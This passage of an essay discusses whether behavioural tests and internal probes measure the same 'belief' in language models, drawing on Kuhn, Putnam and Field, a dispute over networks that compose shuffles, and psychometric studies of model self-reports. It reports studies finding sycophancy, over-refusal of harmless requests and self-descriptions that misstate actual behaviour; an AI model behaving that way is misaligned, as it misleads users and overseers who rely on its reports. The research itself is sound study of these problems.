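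In his later work, Kuhn also applied incommensurability to specialties that exist side by side, whose members use the same words but learned them through different training. This version fits research on language models better than his original one, which concerned theories separated by a scientific revolution. Researchers who test models by their answers and researchers who train probes work at the same time, and both use the word "believes".

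### The argument applied to belief

Someone could use these ideas to argue that the two groups' findings have no bearing on each other:

1. A term gets its meaning from its role in a framework.
2. Behavioural and internal methods give "belief" different roles.
3. So "belief" means different things under the two kinds of method.
4. Claims whose terms differ in meaning can neither agree nor conflict.
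5. So nobody can compare a behavioural finding about a model's beliefs with an internal one.

If the argument is sound, the museum technician's results do not conflict, because the ten answers of "six" and the probe's high scores for both closing times are about different subjects.

The idea that a term gets its meaning from its role in a theory is plausible only if some details of the role don't matter. If every detail mattered, two researchers who trained probes on different layers would mean different things by "belief", and so would one researcher before and after she corrected a mistake in her code. Anyone who uses this idea to argue for incommensurability has to say which differences in role change the meaning. On David Lewis's view, a term refers to whatever comes close enough to fitting its role, so many small differences would not change what it refers to.

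The methods give "belief" different roles if researchers treat their different tests as definitions of belief. But if they treat the tests only as evidence of belief, they may be looking for the same state. So the second premise is true of some pairs of studies and false of others, and a reader can't tell which from the word "believes" alone.

The weakest premise is that claims whose terms differ in meaning can neither agree nor conflict. Israel Scheffler pointed out in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967) that a term's sense can change while it goes on referring to the same thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, since a person can understand both without knowing that both refer to Venus. If one astronomer says that the morning star has an atmosphere and another says that the evening star has none, they can't both be right, even if neither knows that they are talking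 about the same planet.

Hilary Putnam explained in the 1970s how a word could keep referring to the same thing when the theory about it changed. In his account, people fix what a word like "water" refers to partly by using samples, and the word then applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as those samples. People who thought water was an element were therefore talking about the same substance as modern chemists. For "belief", the obvious samples are human beliefs, and a model would have beliefs if it had states of the same kind.

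But a sample belongs to many kinds at once. A human belief is both a state that guides action and a state of a living brain, and a language model might have states of only the first kind. The same problem arises if a researcher uses the states her probe picks out as samples of belief, because they could equally be states that track what sounds plausible. Putnam's account therefore helps less with belief than with water, because people who agree on the samples of belief may still disagree about which of their features matter.

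Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that one word can refer to different things on different occasions, even when the same person uses it. Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, used the name "dephlogisticated air" for a gas he had made. The name referred to oxygen when he reported what it was like to breathe the gas, but to nothing when he meant air with the phlogiston removed, since phlogiston does not exist. A chemist who reads Priestley therefore has to work out what the name refers to each time he uses it.

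Readers can treat papers on language models in the same way. The word "belief" may refer to a pattern in the activations related to plausibility in "the probe detected the model's belief", and to whatever state led to the answer in "the model acted on its belief" a few lines later. Each sentence could be true of the state it refers to, but readers could not infer one from the other.

Hartry Field suggested in 1973 that Newton's "mass" referred partly to rest mass and partly to relativistic mass, and that nothing made either one the correct reading. He proposed that a sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. The same test works for claims about what the museum's assistant believes, if one reading of "believes" is "would usually say so in fresh sessions" and the other is "has activations on the 'true' side of the probe's boundary".

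| Sentence | One reading | Other reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | rest mass: false | relativistic mass: true | neither |
| A body's mass is the same at every speed | rest mass: true | relativistic mass: false | neither |
| At a given speed, twice the mass needs twice the force for the same acceleration | rest mass: true | relativistic mass: true | true |
| The assistant believes that the museum closes at six | fresh sessions: true | probe: true | true |
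| The assistant believes that the museum closes at five | fresh sessions: false | probe: true | neither |

The technician can therefore say that the assistant believes the museum closes at six without choosing between the two readings. To say that it believes the museum closes at five, she has to specify which reading she means. A third reading, such as what the assistant said when she asked for its honest view, might not support the claim about six. Field's method works only if people can list the possible readings, but when they can, everyone can still accept some claims that use a word with two meanings.

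Donald Davidson attacked the idea of untranslatable frameworks in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He argued that we must already understand a good deal of what someone says to find out that her concepts differ from ours. If we could translate nothing she said, we would have no reason to think she was speaking a language. He also observed that Kuhn described earlier science in modern English. Kuhn replied that explaining a word is different from translating it. A historian can teach readers how chemists used "phlogiston", although no modern word or phrase can replace it.

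Research on language models doesn't have to wait for the outcome of this dispute. Both sides already understand the words in "the assistant answered 'six' in ten sessions" and "the probe gave both times high scores", and either side can use such statements in place of "believes". Neither statement contains a term like Ptolemy's "planet". But the two statements no longer appear to be about the same question, and the technician still needs to know how the probe's scores relate to what visitors will hear.

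### Whether one shared model is a common measure

Ptolemy's and Copernicus's followers could compare their theories because they observed the same sky. Researchers who study language models share even more evidence, since they can all rerun the same model on the same input.

Sharing a model is not enough, though, because a probe's score alone doesn't predict what the model will answer. The researcher also has to assume something about how the state she has found affects what the model writes. Suppose the technician expects, from her ten sessions, that the assistant will say "six" to a new visitor 95% of the time. She then makes a second forecast from the probe. She concludes that the assistant holds both times to be true and assumes it will choose between them at random, so she expects "six" half the time. She runs 20 new sessions and gets "six" in 19 of them. That result is about 20,000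 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

The test counts heavily against the combination of the probe's result and the assumption of random choice. A defender of the probe can keep the result by dropping the assumption and saying that the assistant believes both times but repeats the one in its document. This is Duhem's problem again, and it is no worse here than elsewhere in science. The defender must then predict what the assistant will say when the document gives no closing time, and researchers can test that too.

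Claims from different frameworks about what a model will do can therefore be compared by their predictions. But an interpretationist and a representationalist could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether the model believes anything. They would be disagreeing about what evidence is enough to attribute a belief, which is closer to methodological than to semantic incommensurability.

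### Two explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Researchers have disagreed about one kind of network, with each side describing the same neurons in its own terms. The networks learned to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this a group. Given a shuffle y and then a shuffle x, the network has to output the single shuffle with the same effect, written xy.

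Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks in one way, and Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, explained them in another, using the same task and the same design of network. For each possible answer z, the network computes the score

score(z) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

where i runs over the hidden neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and passes the sum on if it is positive. Training sets the values of b, u, l and r, and the network's answer is the z with the highest score.

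Chughtai and colleagues' explanation is easiest to follow on a clock face, where the operations are additions of hours. Adding k hours turns a dial by 30k degrees, and a matrix, a square table of numbers, can describe each turn. Multiplying the matrices for 3 hours and 4 hours gives the matrix for 7 hours. You can test a possible answer by turning the dial back by that many hours and checking how far it is from where it started. The trace of the matrix for this combined turn, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, measures how far off the dial is. If the dial is off by an angle θ, the trace is 2 · cos θ, which is 2 for the right answer of 7 hours, about 1.73 for 8 hours, and −2 for 1 hour.

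Shuffles need larger matrices, but the method is the same. A rule ρ that gives every shuffle a matrix, so that multiplying matrices matches combining shuffles, is called a representation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each z by

trace( ρ(xy) · ρ(z⁻¹) )

where z⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes z. This is highest when z is right. In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One, called the sign, has a single number for each shuffle, +1 or −1. The other, called the standard representation, has matrices with four rows and four columns. The tables of numbers for x, y and z also consisted almost entirely of entries from these two.

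Stander and colleagues explained the network through cosets. Sorting the 120 shuffles by where they send the first card gives five cosets of 24 shuffles each. One neuron might track whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5. If y moves this card to position j, and x moves whatever is in position k to position 5, the card ends up in position 5 only if j = k. The neuron could assign the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five positions and subtract the value for k from the value for j. The difference is zero exactly when the card reaches position 5.

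A neuron passes on only positive sums, so it is active when j is greater than k and inactive otherwise. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when k is greater than j. If either is active, the network can rule out every shuffle that sends the card from position 1 to position 5. There are 25 questions of this form, and their answers together identify the shuffle.

To check how well this fits, Stander and colleagues compared how much each neuron's values varied within cosets with how much they varied overall. In 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards, more than 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. Removing the few neurons that didn't fit did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

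### Why the same evidence fitted both explanations

Stander and colleagues argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits the coset explanation equally well. A little arithmetic makes this clear for the standard representation. Suppose that a possible answer z agrees with the right answer about where k of the five cards go. The trace for z is then

k − 1

A network could instead count how many cosets of the kind described above contain both z and the right answer, which would give k. The two methods rank all 120 answers in the same order, so a close match between the network's scores and the traces can't show that the network multiplies matrices.

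They also reported finding no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it amounts to multiplying +1 and −1. They thought only cosets could explain another result. Replacing max(0, ·) with the absolute value, so that every neuron is active whenever its sum isn't zero, improved the networks even though they had been trained with max(0, ·). Average loss, a measure of error, fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 4 × 10⁻¹³. One would expect this if each neuron distinguishes zero from everything else.

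The two teams also classified the neurons differently. Chughtai and colleagues sorted them by representation, and Stander and colleagues sorted them by subgroup, a smaller group inside the full one that defines a family of cosets. The group of five-card shuffles has 156 subgroups but only seven basic representations, so the two classifications can't match one to one. For one type of subgroup, the neurons used different representations in different training runs. These would be different circuits under the representation account, but Stander and colleagues say they behave identically.

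Kuhn had this kind of cross-classification in mind when he wrote about planets. But here each team could state the other's categories exactly, since both used group theory, and Stander and colleagues tested their rivals' explanation as well as their own. They report that it took "extensive effort" to understand why the two analyses diverged, as Kuhn would have expected of people learning a second vocabulary.

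### A joint explanation and a score

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both groups had missed. It is easiest to picture with four cards and a tetrahedron whose corners are labelled 1 to 4. Every shuffle of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way and leaves the tetrahedron looking the same. Each movement has a matrix, and together these matrices form a representation. The movements that take corner 1 to corner 3 form a coset.

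Suppose a neuron's value for a shuffle is the height, along a fixed direction, of the place where one corner ends up. Researchers can calculate this height from the matrix, so it fits the representation account. The height also depends only on where that corner moves, so it is the same for every shuffle in a coset. With five cards, the figure has five corners in four dimensions, and the values −4 to 4 in the earlier example correspond to the five heights.

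In symbols, a function f of the shuffle g fits the representation account if f(g) = trace(ρ(g) · A) for some fixed matrix A. It fits the coset account if it is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Wu and colleagues proved that it does both exactly when

f(g) = aᵀ · ρ(g) · b

where a is a fixed direction and b is a corner of a figure like the tetrahedron. Neither property implies the other. For example, the trace of ρ(g) itself fits the representation account, but in the standard representation it is not constant on cosets. As descriptions of individual neurons, then, the two earlier findings were both right, and together they said more than either did alone.

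Neither account explained the whole network. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the hidden neurons would multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained how the network chooses among the many possible values that sum to zero in the right cases. Wu and colleagues describe the calculation as a sum over all pairs of corners, with at least one neuron for each pair. Their description also explains a puzzle in the earlier results, which is why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are the same size. The smallest figure for the standard representation has 5 corners and needs at least 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 corners and needs at least 100.

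They then scored the explanations by what each allowed them to prove. A computer program uses the explanation to build an idealised network. For each pair of shuffles it works out the margin by which the idealised network favours the right answer, and a limit on how far the real network's scores could depart from the ideal. If the margin is larger, the real network must be right about that pair. The score is

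proven accuracy = (pairs with margin greater than the limit) / (all pairs)

Anyone could simply run the real network on all 14,400 pairs, so a good explanation should also take less time than that.

| Method, for 100 networks | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

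The program proved an accuracy close to 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest, which is why the average was 50.4%. Many of the networks it failed on depart from the explanation, for example by using different directions for different pairs of corners. Among the 55 networks with no such departure, the average was 91.7%.

A high score is hard to dispute, because the score can never exceed the network's true accuracy, however bad the explanation behind the program. A score of 0% is much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues wrote the program for the coset explanation themselves, and they admit that turning an informal explanation into a proof is an informal step, so an advocate of cosets might write a better program. They had a reason to favour their own explanation, but it failed their own measure for about half of the networks, which suggests that they did not design the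 measure to suit it.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset explanation can't apply, and got results in the same direction. The improvement with absolute values is therefore less decisive than it looked. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for one, and that the reverse is true of proofs.

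Later work continues to mix the two vocabularies. The representation account grew out of research on networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime such as 113. These remainders form a group whose only subgroups are itself and zero, so an exact coset explanation is impossible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless describes such networks in terms of approximate cosets. It relates them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15.

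### Why belief may be harder

Mathematics and further experiments largely resolved the dispute over shuffles, even though it looked like a clash of frameworks. This is evidence that researchers with different concepts can compare their findings. But the participants had several advantages that people who study belief lack.

Wu and colleagues could prove how the two properties of a neuron are related because both properties had exact definitions. Nobody can prove how a disposition to answer "six" is related to a high probe score, because the link depends on how a particular model works. A state might turn out to have both features, as the neurons did, and there would then be more reason to call it a belief than a state with only one. Researchers would have to check each model for such a state, and in some models they may not find one.

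Every input to the network also had a right answer, so everyone agreed on what an explanation had to account for. The museum's technician can check the closing time, but she has no answer key for what the assistant believed when it wrote "five". A proof about the assistant's future answers, if anyone could produce one, would satisfy an interpretationist, but a representationalist would also want evidence about the assistant's internal states.

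Finally, Chughtai, Stander and Wu and their colleagues all wanted to know how the network gets from two shuffles to one, but people who say that a model believes something have different aims. A company may want to forecast what its assistant will tell customers, while a safety researcher may want to know whether the model is lying. A probe that is right 95% of the time might satisfy the company but be useless to the researcher if the other 5% includes the lies. These difficulties don't prevent the company and the researcher from understanding each other, but they could keep disagreeing even after each had fully understood the other's evidence.

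### When people disagree about standards

Dotan and Milli argue that disagreement about standards is enough to make machine learning approaches incommensurable, even without any difference in meaning. Their example is the rise of deep learning, which uses large neural networks. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition for recognising images, with an error rate of 16.4%. The best rate in the two previous years, when nobody had entered a neural network, was 25.8%.

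Dotan and Milli deny that this result simply showed deep learning to be better. Neural networks had won four other computer vision competitions shortly before, with much less effect on the field. ImageNet differed partly in its size. In 2010 it had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories, while its main predecessor had 19,737 images in 20 categories. Deep learning does best with a lot of data and computing power, while other methods often do better with little. Researchers who took ImageNet as the crucial test were therefore also accepting a standard that suited deep learning. Someone who cared about privacy or the cost of computing could reasonably have preferred a different test.

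This shows that the choice of test can favour one side, but it is weaker evidence that the sides had no common measure. The organisers had chosen the images and the way of counting errors before neural networks took part, and by 2014 nearly all entries were neural networks. Researchers who had preferred other methods evidently accepted the result. Both sides could also agree on a conditional claim, such as that one method makes fewer errors with a million images and another with a thousand. But they could not settle by experiment which situation mattered more.

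Dotan and Milli set semantic incommensurability aside because people who build image classifiers are not trying to describe the world. That reason doesn't apply to research on belief, because a researcher who reports that a model believes something is trying to describe the model. She can therefore disagree with other researchers about both meaning and standards.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, use Kuhn's word "paradigm" for two schools within interpretability that they call incompatible. The intrinsic school holds that people can explain only models designed to be explainable, such as decision trees. The post-hoc school holds that people can also explain ordinary neural networks after training, though it may be very hard.

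The intrinsic and post-hoc schools contradict each other, which requires a common language. Both also want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model really reached its output. Madsen and colleagues criticise both schools by that standard, which would be impossible if the two were incommensurable in the strong sense. On the intrinsic side, some models display an "attention" score for each word, but other parts of the network may already have mixed the words together, so the scores can mislead. On the post-hoc side, methods for ranking the importance of words often disagree with one another, and some probes have done as well on untrained models as on trained ones.

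The common standard becomes less secure when researchers try to measure faithfulness. One measure removes the words that an explanation picks out as important and checks whether the model's output changes. Critics reply that the output may change only because the model has never seen text with words missing. Madsen and colleagues discuss three newer approaches that might avoid such problems. Researchers can train a model so that a given method of explanation becomes faithful, train it on incomplete text so that removing words is a fair test, or have it explain itself. Madsen and colleagues consider self-explanation dangerous for now, because models learn in training to give explanations that sound right to people, who don't know how the models work either.

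They recommend a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness for each category of explanation. This would let researchers compare one ranking of important words with another, but not with a model's own account of its reasons. The technician could delete the closing time from the assistant's document and see whether its answer changed. To test its statement that it was sure the answer was five, she would first have to decide what the assistant should do differently if that statement were true.

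## How to test whether two methods measure the same thing

Psychologists who write an anxiety test have the same problem as the technician, because nobody has a record of how anxious each person actually is. They have developed ways to check what a test measures and whether two tests measure the same thing, and researchers now apply some of these methods to language models.

### Testing without an answer key

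A construct is a property, such as anxiety or degree of belief, that researchers infer from measurements because they cannot observe it directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct it is supposed to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) illustrates this with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. A researcher who makes the anxiety claim needs further results, for example that X correlates with another anxiety test and with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, but hardly at all with career aims.

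In their view, a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. They called this system of laws a nomological network, and it plays much the same role as the theory T in David Lewis's account of "belief". Two procedures measure the same thing if the network connects both to the same construct. For example, physicists use "temperature" for both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although no single procedure works for both, because one theory explains both measurements.

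People who rely on different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine that person A uses "aggressiveness" for open assault on others, while person B also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may then convince B that a test measures aggressiveness and convince A that it does not. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. A researcher commits it if she treats the "belief" found by a probe and the "belief" inferred from behaviour as one state without checking. The "jangle fallacy" is assuming that two things differ because their names do, such as counting "sycophancy" and "agreeableness bias" as two tendencies when a research group had only renamed its measure.

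Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Researchers who borrow a questionnaire from psychology therefore can't assume it works well even for people.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more systematic check in 1959. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate (convergent validity). They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method (discriminant validity).

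Suppose that the technician writes 200 statements about the museum. Half of them match the assistant's document and half contradict it, and she makes sure that plausible statements are equally common in both halves. She wants to measure how far the assistant believes each statement and how plausible it finds it. She measures both through its answers, by asking what odds it would accept on the statement and how common such an arrangement is among museums. She also measures both with probes, one trained on true and false statements and one on plausible and implausible ones. The invented results are these:

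| | Belief, answers | Plausibility, answers | Belief, probe | Plausibility, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, answers | .80 | .60 | .20 | .00 |
| Plausibility, answers | .60 | .80 | .00 | .20 |
| Belief, probe | .20 | .00 | .80 | .60 |
| Plausibility, probe | .00 | .20 | .60 | .80 |

The figures on the diagonal are reliabilities, which express how well a measure agrees with itself when she repeats it with reworded questions or a probe trained on new examples. The two measures of belief agree at only .20. The two probes agree at .60, although they are supposed to measure different things. This is the pattern she would get if each score had the form

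score = √0.2 · trait + √0.6 · method + √0.2 · noise

where the three parts are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Two measures that share only a trait then have a correlation of .2, and two that share only a method have a correlation of .6. The method might contribute a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests, in the case of the answers, or a sensitivity to sentence length, in the case of the probes.

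If she had used only the probes, she might have concluded that the assistant tends to believe whatever sounds plausible. The zeros in the table are evidence against this, because belief measured by the answers is uncorrelated with plausibility measured by the probe. The correlation of .20 between the two measures of belief indicates that they have something in common, but it is far too low for her to use one in place of the other.

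Researchers have begun to run such checks on AI systems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the matrix to 56 benchmarks and tests whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure different concepts. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a set of benchmarks is a more trustworthy measure of a general capability if it has both convergent and discriminant validity.

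Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that the choice of method greatly affected the results for eight open models. They measured ten values and five personality traits in two ways, with standard questionnaires and by the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to real users' queries. Earlier research had linked these replies to the values and traits of the people they appeal to. Two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of .74, and two others ranked its traits similarly, at .77. The questionnaire rankings agreed much less with the reply-based rankings, with average correlations of .28 and .31 for values and .11 and .26 for traits.

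The contrast is probably a little exaggerated. One of the personality questionnaires is a shortened version of the other, so some of their agreement comes from repeated items. A ranking of five traits is also coarse, since swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to .9. But Song and colleagues have evidence that the questionnaires agree because their items make it obvious which trait they are about. When the researchers reworded the items to be less obvious, the models answered less consistently. For people, the two methods were related, since a person's questionnaire scores helped predict which of the replies resembled their own thinking.

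### Self-reports and behaviour in 25 models

Questionnaires written for people may ask about the wrong traits. A model could describe itself accurately and still score badly if nothing in its behaviour corresponds to, say, extraversion. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 new items about what models do, such as refusing harmless requests or giving more background than the user wanted. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Contreras identified five traits from the patterns in the answers, including guardedness (a tendency to refuse and be cautious) and verbosity.

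To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies for the five traits. Three language models rated the full set, each skipping replies from its own developer's models. For each trait, Contreras computed how well the measures agreed about which models had more of it.

| Trait | Self-report and people | People and machine raters | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
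|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Mean | .09 | .51 | .44 | .15 |

The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only .09 with the human ratings, while people and machine raters agreed at .51. Guardedness provides the strongest evidence of this mismatch, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and the machine raters largely agreed with them. Observers could evidently see which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions did not match. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

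The self-reports were still highly consistent. Items for the same trait agreed closely, and a model's scores hardly changed between the first 15 rounds and the last 15. A researcher who checked only the questionnaire's internal consistency would have thought it excellent. The machine raters might also have reassured her, because their scores for responsiveness had a correlation of .53 with the self-reports, compared with .18 for people's scores. This difference could be due to chance in a sample this small, or language models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant is like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others.

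With 25 models, many of them related, the correlations for single traits are very uncertain. The 95% interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70. The interval for the average across the five traits runs from −.07 to .18, so a moderate average correlation is unlikely. The 20 prompts may have given the models little chance to show some traits. Some of the 300 items described a scenario and offered four possible responses, and these ranked the models quite differently from the items that asked for agreement with a statement. The low correlations with behaviour might therefore come partly from the rating scale.

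### Correcting for unreliable measures

Even two measures of exactly the same thing will have a correlation below 1 if either is noisy. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. Random errors make each set of scores vary more, but they don't make the two sets rise and fall together, so they lower the correlation by a predictable factor:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ · r₂)

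where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose that the reliability of the self-reports is .9, which is slightly below the figures Contreras obtained, and that the agreement of .51 between people and machines can stand in for the reliability of the behavioural ratings. Then

.09 / √(.9 × .51) = .09 / .68 ≈ .13

Noise of this size explains very little of the gap. Even the top of the interval, .18, would rise only to about .27.

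The .51 is only a rough substitute for a reliability. Reliability is the agreement between two repetitions of the same procedure, such as ratings by two panels of people drawn from the same population, but people and machines are different kinds of rater. The machines' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of .87 with the number of words in a reply, while people's had a correlation of .44, so the machines were partly rating something else, which would make .51 too low. Shared biases would make it too high, and so would the greater precision of the machines' scores, which were based on over eight times as many replies. Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings directly by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves. The average was .44, and the corrected correlations in the table average .15, which is close to the rough result.

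The correction can also make a weak finding look strong. The corrected figure of .71 for verbosity depends on a reliability of .31, which is an estimate from limited data. If the true reliability were .5, the corrected correlation would fall below .6. The formula removes only random error. If a questionnaire consistently measures how readily a model agrees with any statement, its reliability will be high and the correction will not remove that bias.

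### Advice in concrete situations

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tried to match the self-reports more closely to the behaviour. They reworded statements from psychological questionnaires to describe how a model tends to give advice, for example that it recommends considering someone's point of view when upset with them. For each of 155 such statements, they had a language model write 16 situations in which a user has to choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. They kept the 2,262 situations that three annotators all approved, and ten more annotators chose their preferred action in each. Then 25 models gave advice in their own words, 20 times per situation, and another model sorted the replies by the action they recommended.

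Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with the advice they gave users. They used only situations in which fewer than 70% of the annotators agreed, because a generally cautious model might make an exception where one answer is clearly better. This excluded a case in which a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked her savings or work schedule. All ten annotators preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking. In the comparison, all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

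These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the middle of a rating scale doesn't correspond to a 50% rate of impulsive advice. Whoever writes the situations decides how attractive the impulsive action is, and in these situations many of the annotators preferred it too. A model could be less impulsive than most advisers and still recommend the impulsive action in 55% of cases. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice than others, which is better evidence of a mismatch because it doesn't depend on the midpoint of either scale. The instruction to commit to one action may also have affected the results, because a model that would normally have explained both options had to pick one.

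### Within one conversation and across two

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement under some conditions. It asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a specific behaviour, then gave them a task involving that behaviour. The tasks were a card game with risky choices, a test of conformity, a test of how the model states and updates its confidence (used as a measure of honesty), and a word-sorting test of implicit bias. Each model went through about 54 versions with different settings and prompts. The questionnaire and task were either in the same conversation or in separate ones.

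| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Self-report with itself, across the two set-ups | Behaviour with itself, across the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

In a shared conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was .40, about as high as for people. When the researchers separated the conversations, most of the agreement remained for honesty, but it disappeared for sycophancy. Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. General personality questionnaires predicted almost nothing in either set-up.

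The last two columns help explain why. The models described their sycophancy fairly consistently, but how sycophantic they were with the questionnaire in the conversation did not predict how sycophantic they were without it. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour. Models that evaluated a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. Spearman's correction can't be applied to sycophancy, because it would require the square root of a negative number. For honesty, it would raise the correlation from .53 to about .88 if the consistency figures are treated as reliabilities. That assumption is generous, because the two set-ups weren't identical, but the result suggests that noise in the behaviour accounts for much of the gap between .53 and a perfect correlation.

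For implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias gave more stereotyped answers. Their self-reports could therefore be used to predict their behaviour, but only by expecting the opposite of what they claimed. Kocielnik and colleagues note that people who try to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, a negative correlation supports a construct only if the construct's theoretical network predicts it, and here the correlation is better evidence of a tendency to compensate than of a lack of bias.

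These correlations are compatible with the .09 in Contreras's study, because Kocielnik and colleagues compared versions of the same model, while Contreras compared different models. A model's self-report might reflect how a prompt has changed its behaviour without indicating whether it is more honest than other models.

### What a low correlation leaves open

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when two tests that should agree do not, a researcher can't tell from the correlation alone whether the fault lies in one test, in the other, or in her idea of the construct. For language models, such a disagreement has at least three possible explanations: the methods measure different constructs, one of them is a poor instrument, or the model has no stable trait for them to measure.

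She can often narrow these down by repeating each method separately. For guardedness, both the self-reports and the observers' ratings were consistent when repeated, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The questionnaire probably measured something real but different from the caution observers saw. Contreras suggests that it measured a self-description that developers instil in training without making the model's behaviour match. If so, the questionnaire is a poor measure of caution but might be a good measure of how developers have taught a model to present itself.

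Sycophancy in separate conversations fits the third explanation better. The self-reports were fairly stable but the behaviour was not, so even a perfect questionnaire could not have predicted the behaviour. But a finding of "no stable trait" applies only to the contexts that the researcher compared. A model's sycophancy might depend in a regular way on what came earlier in the conversation. For example, the model might defer after it has expressed approval of deferring. The researcher could then describe the sycophancy with a rule, even though a single score per model would be meaningless.

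The technician could make the same checks with her 200 statements. If the odds the assistant accepts change whenever she rewords the question, the assistant's answers are too noisy to count as evidence against the probe. If both measures are steady but still disagree, she has reason to think they measure different things, and more sessions of the same kind won't help her decide which one to call "belief".

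A high correlation doesn't by itself show that two methods measure the same thing, because both can depend on a third factor, as the self-reports and the machine raters may have done. To rule this out, researchers have to change something and see how the two measures change.

### Changing the state that one method identifies

Cronbach and Meehl already recommended this kind of experiment. If a test is supposed to measure how involved people are in a task, the experimenter can try to make them more involved and see whether their scores rise. With a language model, the experimenter can intervene more directly by finding an internal state with one method, changing it, and checking whether the other method's reading changes as expected.

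In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared self-ratings with probes in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity on replies each model had written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. Each model then had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After each reply, in a side branch that did not affect the conversation, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was at that moment.

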